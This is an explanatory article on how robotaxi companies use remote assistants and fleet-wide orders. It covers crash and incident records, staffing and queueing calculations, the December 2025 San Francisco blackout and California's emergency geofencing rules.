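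Tesla has reported five crashes that happened while a remote operator was in control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In Austin, one operator drove a car onto a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. In the other three crashes, later in 2026, cars moving at 2 mph or less hit a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin.

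Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that every remote intervention to appear in a crash report ended in a collision. This is to be expected, since crash reports cover only crashes. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of interventions end in a crash. Remote operators also take over cars that are already stuck, often in places where any driver might scrape something.

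The five reports suggest that the speed limit keeps damage down and that remote drivers misjudge short distances, as one would expect of people working from camera images. Having a safety monitor in the car did not prevent the two faster crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that the monitor had asked for help both times.

### What the companies told the senator

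The table combines figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, and from the companies' letters. Latency here means the time a message takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant.

| Company | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Where the assistants work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140; 500 at worst | Michigan |
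| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas and California |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States |

The report treats these delays as a serious risk because a dangerous situation can develop in tenths of a second. This is a strong objection to remote driving. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit. Even the shorter distance is enough to hit a nearby obstacle such as a tree stump.

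Network delay is a much weaker objection to remote assistance than to remote driving. A car that has stopped to ask about some cones does not rely on the assistant to avoid a collision, and most of the wait is the time the person takes to look and answer. Sending the question to the Philippines instead of Michigan adds roughly 0.2 seconds to the round trip, in which a pedestrian walks about 30 centimetres. In the few seconds the assistant takes to answer, a pedestrian can cross a whole lane, so the scene can change even if the connection adds no delay.

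Waymo and the senator's office are each partly right about distance. Waymo's centres in Arizona and Michigan are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency, so distance alone doesn't determine the delay. But Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency.

Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, and about half of its assistants are in the Philippines, according to the company's letter. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and Waymo trains them on local road rules. The Event Response Team works only in the United States. Markey's office objects that someone who influences cars on American roads should have passed an American test, and it also worries about cybersecurity and foreign law. Miller, who defends remote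 assistance in general, agrees that staffing it across borders makes oversight and accountability harder.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey's office considers this figure a measure of how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them itself, and that the detailed data are trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies have no standard way of counting, so their numbers could be misleading.

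A better argument against publicizing request rates comes from Koopman, a critic of the industry, who warns that pressure to reduce requests works against safety. A car that requests help less often may have become more capable or may be guessing more, and it would rise in a published ranking either way.

Besides request rates, Markey asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and whether remote assistance had contributed to any crash or near miss. The companies could work out both answers from the logs they keep. Only Motional answered the second question with a plain no, though its cars usually also have a person on board. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential, five weeks after the Austin error described below. Tesla did not answer the question in its published letter, although two of its remote operators had crashed cars by then.

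In the report's last finding, Markey's office wrote that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant had been looking at old images. Tesla, whose letter is vaguer than the others, promised a "safety envelope" that includes limits on speed and acceleration and a check of the connection. The office thought an incident in Austin cast doubt on the companies' claim.

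### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has two lanes each way and a turning lane, with no barrier between opposing traffic. It was daylight and the road was dry. Texas law required drivers to stop.

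NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what followed. An empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went by in the eastbound lane to its right.

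An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

Waymo had already issued a software recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses, and NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't include what the assistant's screen showed or how long the assistant took to answer.

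In his report, Markey cites the incident and asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether latency was to blame, but he doesn't mention that the assistant was in Michigan. The assistant was therefore in one of Waymo's faster centres, in a country where yellow school buses are familiar. Answering the car's question required only a correct reading of the scene, not knowledge of Texas law. The error shows that bringing every job back to the United States would not eliminate this kind of mistake, though a single case can't show that assistants in the Philippines are just as reliable.

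The incident also suggests that a human at the wheel might not have solved the problem, since the other five vehicles presumably had human drivers with a direct view of the bus, and they passed it too. The self-driving car initially stopped, then moved again because of a remote assistant's answer.

### How the exchange fails

The prompt in Austin combined two questions, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The car might reasonably do the same thing in both cases, but the assistant could not specify which part of the question the answer addressed. The prompt also did not cover whether it was safe to go or whether children were crossing. People can answer narrow questions quickly, and the company can check the answers afterwards, but an assistant may answer such a question without considering the situation.

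A wrong "No" from the assistant could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps another minute. A designer could therefore have the car ask a second assistant before passing anything that looks like a school bus, or have it wait until the bus moves off.

An assistant also hasn't seen what happened just before joining, as a driver would have. A driver coming up East Oltorf Street might have seen the bus slow down and its lights come on. The assistant joined after the car had stopped, when other traffic was passing the bus, which may have suggested that there was nothing to stop for. This is a guess, as the NTSB has not said what influenced the answer. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and measuring handling time may discourage them from taking a longer look.

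Koopman thinks a person joining a very confusing scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. Most requests are surely simpler, but the assistant has the difficult task of recognising the ones that aren't.

Images can be out of date, or accurate but misleading. A flashing lamp is dark part of the time, so a still picture or a stuttering video might show it unlit. The stop arms should have been visible either way, so this probably doesn't fully explain what happened in Austin. In other scenes, the car's own sensors offer some protection against delay. If a child steps into the road after the assistant has looked, the software can detect the child and wait.

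The companies' reassurance is believable when the assistant suggests a path, but much less so when the assistant answers a question of fact. The car's software can check a suggested path because it can detect a cyclist or a wall in the way, whatever the assistant believes. When the car asks about a fact it couldn't establish itself, it has much less to check the answer against. Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but the Austin answer was about the state of a light. The same weakness explains the earlier red-light case in San Francisco, where, according to Koopman, the assistant had reported the light as green.

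The car may also fail to ask for help. Koopman gives the example of freshly poured concrete, which cars from two robotaxi companies drove into because nothing in their training had prepared the software to recognise the danger. He thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car didn't detect that it needed to call a person. The operator in Tempe could have looked up, but a remote assistant sees nothing until the request arrives, so even an alert, well-trained assistant can't compensate for this failure.

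The questions will not necessarily get easier as the cars improve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The cars can now get round most of these unaided, and the share has fallen to about 6%. The company feeds the routes that people have reviewed back into training, so the software gradually takes over whatever assistants do most often. The remaining questions are presumably rarer and stranger, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

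### Advice or decision

Waymo sums up its position as "advice, not control". Assistants don't watch the cars continuously, don't steer them and are not there to prevent collisions. A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 fits this description. A nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. No remote person could have helped in the moment before the collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions an assistant only after the impact. The assistant, again in Novi, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

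In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman distinguishes six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. He argues that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question.

- An operator continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as the steering.
- A supervisor watches the automation and must step in even if it doesn't ask.
- A decider answers a specific question or approves a plan when the automation asks.
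- A responder deals with something open-ended, such as a stuck car or the aftermath of a crash.
- A person on standby has to be alert and available to take up one of the other roles.
- A maintainer keeps the equipment fit for use.

Tesla's remote drivers are operators while they have control. The assistant in the Austin school-bus case was a decider, and the one in Santa Monica was a responder. Mistakes by responders can be the most dangerous. After a collision, someone may need to check that nobody is under the car before it moves, possibly using sensors damaged in the impact. Responders can also spend most of their day on the phone. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes an assistant at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, who spent several hours of a hailstorm checking that cars had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside.

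Koopman argues that deciders should have a safety duty because anyone whose answer can change what the car does helps to determine its behaviour and should take due care. If no answer could change anything, there would be no reason to ask. Waymo can reply that it often asks as an extra precaution, when the software could have managed alone. Koopman has anticipated this reply and finds it unconvincing, because the answer to an optional question can still be wrong, and acting on it can leave the car worse off than if it hadn't asked.

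The dilemma seems sound, but it shows only that some answers matter, not how many. Waymo's claim that most requests resolve themselves suggests that a large share of answers don't matter. The dilemma is also compatible with much of what Waymo says, since an assistant may have no control over the steering and still decide whether the car passes a school bus.

The industry's firmer claim, that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task, is harder to defend. It appears in a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies in the field. But Koopman points out that reading a traffic light or identifying an object is part of that task, even if it is far from the whole. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the consortium's document. The audit is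 useful evidence about training and procedures, but it can't show whether the document correctly separates assistance from driving.

Miller compares a request to phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant hears the advice but remains responsible for the answer. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) replies that the comparison fails because a machine can't be held accountable. He calls it "accountability laundering" to say that the computer was in charge when a person's answer caused the harm. But he doesn't want to put all the blame on the assistant, because a poor procedure or a badly designed screen can make a mistake almost inevitable.

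The choice of words has practical consequences for remote assistants. Their working conditions are mainly a matter for their employers if they only offer optional advice. But if a child's safety may depend on their decisions, the research on tired and distracted operators applies to them as well. No US federal standard limits how long a remote assistant may work. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

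## How many cars one remote team can supervise

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send requests for help and how long each request takes to answer. It depends even more on whether many requests arrive at once, as they did when San Francisco lost power in December 2025.

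### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can look after. They estimate it as follows:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably on its own. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person spends on it at each intervention. Each machine therefore takes IT minutes of the person's time in every NT + IT minutes, so one person can supervise up to (NT + IT) / IT machines.

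If a car drives for two hours between requests for help and an assistant needs one minute to answer each request, the fan-out, or number of cars one assistant can supervise, is 121. At that rate, 70 assistants could supervise almost 8,500 cars. If each car drives for only ten minutes between requests, the fan-out drops to 11, and 800 cars in a single city would need 73 assistants, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide.

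Real teams can't reach these numbers, because the formula assumes that requests arrive neatly one after another and that the assistant is never idle or tired. It also leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what is happening around a car they have just joined, which *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the context-switch cost. Adding Koopman's 45 seconds for a very confusing scene to every one-minute answer would cut the fan-out from 121 to about 70.

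Workload lowers the number further. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that mostly flew themselves. Their performance and situational awareness were markedly worse with 16. The results suggested that people make more mistakes once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. The limit of 16 doesn't carry over to robotaxis, because the participants had to track all their missiles at once, while a Waymo assistant deals with one car at a time. The 70% threshold may well apply, in which case a company that keeps its assistants busy all the time will get worse answers from them.

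### Waiting in one queue

Fan-out also ignores chance. Cars that ask every two hours on average will sometimes ask in the same few seconds. Call centres have the same problem, and many estimate their staffing with the Erlang C formula. It gives the probability that a new request has to wait:

$$P_C = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!} + \dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

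N is the number of assistants on duty. A equals λ/μ, where λ is the average number of requests that arrive per minute and μ is the average number one assistant can answer per minute. A is therefore the average number of assistants at work at any moment. The sum runs over i, the number of open requests, from 0 to N − 1, and the exclamation mark means factorial (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Each term in the sum is the relative likelihood of having i requests open, and the term on top is the relative likelihood that every assistant is busy. The fraction is the share of the time in which nobody is free to take a new request.

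The formula works only if N is larger than A. Otherwise, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them and the queue keeps growing. The formula also assumes that all assistants share one queue and, most importantly here, that requests are independent of one another.

This example uses Waymo's actual numbers of cars and assistants. The request rates, the one-minute answers and the 800 cars in one city are assumptions.

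| | Ordinary hour | Trouble in one city |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car in that city (800 cars) | One every two hours | Six an hour |
| Requests per car elsewhere (2,200 cars) | One every two hours | One every two hours |
| Requests arriving per minute | 25 | About 98 |
| Requests 70 assistants can answer per minute | 70 | 70 |
| Growth of the queue per minute | None | About 28 |

In the ordinary hour, λ is 25 and μ is 1, so A is 25 and the assistants are busy 36% of the time. The probability that a request has to wait is less than one in a billion. When the 800 cars run into trouble, the number of open requests grows by about 28 a minute. After ten minutes, about 280 cars are waiting, and a new request joins a queue that will take the team about four minutes to clear.

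This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. With that correction, the queue would grow more slowly and the wait would level off at a little over four minutes, with about 300 cars standing still. But an assistant looking at a dark, crowded junction may well take longer than a minute. At 90 seconds per answer, the same team could handle only 47 requests a minute.

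The other 2,200 cars wait just as long, although nothing has happened in their cities, because all the cars share one queue. Trouble in one city therefore delays answers in every city unless the company keeps some assistants in reserve.

### Why a large pool is efficient

When requests are independent, a shared queue needs far fewer staff than separate queues. If Waymo divided the 25 requests a minute among ten teams, each would need 8 people to keep the chance of waiting below 1%, or 80 in all. A single team would need 39 for the same result. Busy minutes for one group of cars usually coincide with quiet minutes for another, so the peaks partly cancel out.

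As a rule of thumb, the number of open requests varies by about the square root of its average. With an average of 25, the typical variation is 5, or 20%. With an average of 2,500 it is 50, or 2%. A large operator therefore needs a proportionally smaller reserve than a small one. (Waymo's own pool is less flexible than this suggests, because some requests can go only to the assistants certified for them.)

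*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) repeats one of the more optimistic staffing estimates, which Goodall made in 2020. He estimated that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, if automated systems did all the driving. He assumed that a car needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. On average, about 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, or more than 600 for each operator employed.

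Waymo's actual staffing suggests that the first assumption, one request every 397 hours, is far too low for robotaxis today. At that rate, Waymo's 3,000 cars would send fewer than eight requests an hour in total, and one person could answer them. A disengagement in a test car is a different event from a request to a remote assistant.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a more elaborate form of remote help. When a car needs help, the software simulates many ways the next few moments could go and sends each one to a different person, so that an answer is ready whichever one happens. Each request therefore arrives as a batch of tasks, possibly hundreds.

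Daw and colleagues found economies of scale when requests became more frequent, but not when they arrived in larger batches. People in the Los Angeles area drive about 2.1 times as many miles as people in the Minneapolis area, but in the model Los Angeles needed only 1.8 times as many operators. Doubling the size of every batch, however, exactly doubled the staff required, because all the tasks in a batch arrive together and their fluctuations don't cancel out. They say a manager who treats batches as a higher rate of ordinary requests will always hire too few people.

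Their batches come from one car, but they expect rapid bursts of separate requests to behave in much the same way. A power cut produces such a burst, because hundreds of cars meet dark traffic signals within minutes of each other and all ask for help. The stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan is another case of many cars getting into difficulty together. In such cases, adding cars from the same city to the pool raises the peak instead of smoothing it.

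Goodall considers an extreme case in which all of the about 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at an average moment need a remote driver at once, for example because the authorities have blocked their navigation during an emergency. There would be almost eight cars for every operator in the country, including those off shift. If each car took an operator five minutes, the last cars would wait more than half an hour.

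Some requests need an immediate response. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers remote supervisors who watch cars merge onto a motorway and take control if necessary. A supervisor has to be free as soon as the merge begins, so the team must be large enough to keep the chance that everyone is busy below a chosen risk limit. That model, too, assumes that cars arrive at different slip roads independently.

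### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out in the affected districts. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday.

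Before some of these crossings, the car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and stayed stopped until someone answered. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its service was new, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to base. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

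A queue could explain the sudden change after five quiet hours. A team can look fine from outside whether it is 60% or 90% busy, but once requests arrive faster than it can answer them, the delay grows every minute. Waymo has not explained the timing of the surge, which came at around dusk, when traffic had become worse.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, so some press reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the count overstates the trouble at dark signals. The count also doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted, because a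 two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count as one.

The city's records give some idea of the longer ones. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Three others affected the fire department:

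- At 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it before other units could get in.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m. a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue while another fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher who had called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

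The first of these happened well before the surge in requests, so it may have had a different cause. SFMTA says it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to write everything down.

Like the queue for remote assistance, Waymo's telephone hotline for police, firefighters and dispatchers who need a car moved was overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the hotline. The delays came while the city was handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day because of the power cut. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when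 dispatchers made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

With the phone line jammed during San Francisco's power outages, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He sent the first text, about the car on Grant Avenue, at 5:46 p.m.

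Waymo's cars remained on the streets for a time after it suspended the service. SFMTA received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A car without a passenger still has to drive somewhere to park, and in a blacked-out district that may mean crossing more dark signals and sending more requests to remote staff. Waymo had its cars pull over and then sent them back to its depots in waves. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, according to the company, staff or tow trucks had to fetch 62 cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves, while the city had documented at least four.

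### More assistants or fewer questions

Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Cyprus Mail (2025) that federal rules should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want operators to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" compared with an earthquake.

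In the worked example, the team would have to grow from 70 people to about 125 to keep waits rare. The additional 55 would have to be trained and available within minutes, but they would be idle nearly all year. At the March hearing, Waymo said it can add assistants as demand rises, but according to KQED it couldn't say how many it had added for such surges. When a city supervisor objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines, Waymo replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible for cars that were waiting for minutes.

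Most of Waymo's changes instead reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a district "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

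This is a better remedy than hiring. If the 800 cars in the example went back to requesting help once every two hours, the load would return to 25 requests a minute and the existing team would have plenty of time. But the remedy removes a human check from each crossing, and Waymo hasn't published how often that check had caught a mistake. If assistants almost always answered "go", little is lost. The remedy also works only for the kind of emergency it was designed for. After an earthquake, cars would need help with rubble, crowds and broken roads, which a single message to the fleet couldn't provide.

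Waymo cars were involved in gridlock in San Francisco again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The gridlock doesn't show that the fix for dark signals failed, because holiday crowds can stall cars for reasons unrelated to remote staffing. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The December hotline took far longer than that.

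### Which car to help first

When a remote team can't answer every car promptly, it can answer the most urgent ones first. Peng and colleagues built FleetAgent, a language model that runs on a central server and scores each car's urgency from 0 to 10. Each car sends the model a description of the road, the objects around it and its planned path. The model returns the score with a short explanation, which should help the operator understand the situation faster. Each message from a car is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the raw camera images, so a large fleet could send updates often.

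To train and test the model, the researchers took recordings of human driving and replaced some of the real paths with unsuitable ones, such as speeding up behind a slower car. They report that their model made 19.9% fewer errors in judging when to intervene than a general-purpose model that received the same scenes as text. The test used prepared scenes, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform during a blackout.

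The scale could rank cars poorly in a blackout. A score of 0 means the car's plan is safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger. A robotaxi stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out is safe but inefficient, so it would presumably score about 5 whether it was blocking an ambulance or nobody. To be useful in a city emergency, a ranking would have to account for who is stuck behind the car, which dispatchers often know before the company does.

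Cars can also get stuck behind each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that images of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. Freeing them may require moving one particular car first, which is difficult if the assistants treat every request as a separate problem. An assistant could correctly tell the third car in a row that the junction is clear, but that car still couldn't move until the two ahead of it did.

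## Orders sent to a whole fleet

Robotaxi companies send many kinds of orders to their whole fleets, most of them routine. These orders determine where the cars may go, whether they may go at all, and which version of the driving software they run, but the automated driving system still does the driving. For example, when Waymo's staff mark a district as blacked out, one message to the cars replaces hundreds of separate answers from remote assistants.

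### What a company controls from its operations centre

Dispatch is the most frequent kind of order. The company's software matches a booking to a car and sends the car a destination over the mobile network. It sends cars without bookings to a waiting place or a charger.

In a service pause, the company stops offering trips and tells its cars to park or return to base. A closed area is a milder measure. Staff draw a boundary on the map, and the cars plan routes around it until staff remove it.

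If one car meets a blocked street, its report can change the map that all the others use. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial service, requires companies to keep their maps up to date continually and to consider reliable public information where appropriate. If a car mistakes a parked lorry for a road closure, however, its report may lead the whole fleet to avoid an open street. The company can wait for a second report or have a person check the first, but the other cars then use the old map for longer.

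A software update changes how the cars drive. Companies usually send one to make an improvement or fix a defect, but the same rules also require them to update their cars by the day a changed traffic rule takes effect.

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Order | What triggers it | What reaches the car | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | A booking or expected demand | A destination | Seconds, plus the drive |
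| Service pause | A storm, a power cut or a newly found fault | An instruction to park or return to base | Minutes to send, hours to clear the streets |
| Closed area | A fire, a flood or a street event | A boundary to stay outside | Seconds to minutes after staff decide |
| Shared map or hazard report | One car's sensors or a public notice | A change to the map | Minutes, or longer if a person checks it |
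| Software update | An improvement, a defect or a new law | New driving software, normally installed while parked | Days to weeks for the whole fleet |

Network delay accounts for very little of the time a fleet order takes. In the figures that companies gave Senator Markey, the longest one-way delay was half a second. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service almost six hours after the first traffic signals went dark, and clearing the streets took hours more. To speed up its fleet orders, a company mainly has to notice problems and make decisions sooner.

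### California's emergency zones

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have also been able to close an area to driverless cars. This power comes from AB 1777, a 2024 state law, and from DMV rules adopted in April 2026. FindLaw (2025) reproduces the statute, and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the matching definitions. These two sources and the deployment rules set out the following procedure.

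1. An official notifies a company that they wish to begin sending zone orders, which the law calls emergency geofencing messages. The company has 30 business days to supply the information they need to do so.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies the place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders all qualify as officials. The message also includes an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
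3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area.
4. Cars inside the area leave, and the others plan routes around it.
5. The zone ends when its time runs out, unless the official extends it.
6. If the company doesn't comply, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The company must send its order within two minutes, but the rules set no deadline for the last car to leave. California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) makes the duty sound stricter by stating that any car already in the zone "must exit" and that no others may enter. Its list of highlights gives the narrower requirement that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

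California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes between the draft and the adopted rules, supports the narrower reading. Commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. The department agreed and rewrote the definition of an avoidance area and the duty to respond to match the statute. A company that sends the order after 90 seconds has therefore met the time limit, even if one of its cars is still in the zone ten minutes later. The company may still face action over that car, since the DMV can also act against operations that pose an unreasonable risk.

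San Francisco also wanted the statutory wording, but because of how it deals with duration. SFMTA told the DMV that officials should set the duration and extend it where needed, because some incidents restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can resume before all the responders have left. The adopted rules allow that, but they don't expressly provide for ending a zone early. If a fire expected to last three hours is out in one, robotaxis may stay away for two more. An earlier version of the bill would have required officials to tell the company when the situation had cleared, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

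Orders are also limited by the definition of an emergency, which has to be a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A burst water main qualifies, but on a plain reading the crowds at a Fourth of July celebration don't, even if they badly hold up traffic, because the city knows the date. An official could issue an order if someone collapsed in the crowd, but for the event itself the city would have to rely on other powers or on the company's cooperation.

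The penalties come mainly from the DMV's rules. The statute bars the department from renewing or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the duties on emergency phone lines, voice links and overrides, but this condition doesn't include zone orders. Under the deployment rules, the DMV can act against a company that breaks any of them, normally after 30 days' written notice. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company may then request a hearing, which must be held within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

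The DMV can restrict a fleet to fewer cars, a smaller area or shorter hours. It can also require a test driver or support staff in each car, which would bring back human supervision where central control had failed.

Separately, police can give the company a notice when an individual car appears to have broken a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024), and the department can use the accumulated reports to adjust permits.

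### One correction for every car

The main safety argument for central control is that a company can correct all its cars at once. A driver who nearly hits a child may be more careful afterwards, but other drivers learn nothing from it. When engineers fix a fault in a robotaxi's software, they can send the fix to every car that runs that software.

Until they do, every car has the same fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an example. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its other side. It passed the arm that keeps children from walking close in front of the bus and the extended stop arm.

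NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only this one case, but it estimated that 2,000 cars ran the same system and together drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a million miles would happen about twice a week. NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo issued its recall in December, more than two months after the Atlanta incident. In the United States, a recall is a formal declaration that a vehicle has a safety defect, and the remedy for faulty software can be an update sent over the network. Updating a fleet may take only days, but first someone must notice the error, and engineers must find its cause and test a correction.

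The following month, the Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the software on every car doesn't correct mistakes by remote assistants. It also fixes only the causes engineers have found, and one kind of violation can have several causes.

The Austin violation doesn't prove that the recall failed. To judge the recall, NHTSA would need to compare the number of violations per stopped bus the cars met before and after the update. A count of violations can rise simply because the fleet has grown.

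The next large recall was for a different fault. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, Miller (2026) reported for a Los Angeles television station in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. That was about twice the number of cars in NHTSA's school-bus investigation eight months earlier, which roughly doubled both the benefit of a single correction and the number of cars that could have the same fault.

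Construction sites are difficult to handle by map alone, because a ramp can be open in the evening and closed by morning. The car has to recognise the cones and barriers itself. While engineers work on that, the company can send a cruder order that keeps the whole fleet off the affected ramps or roads. Such an order takes minutes to send, and nobody needs to know why the cars fail, but it also keeps them off many roads they would have driven well.

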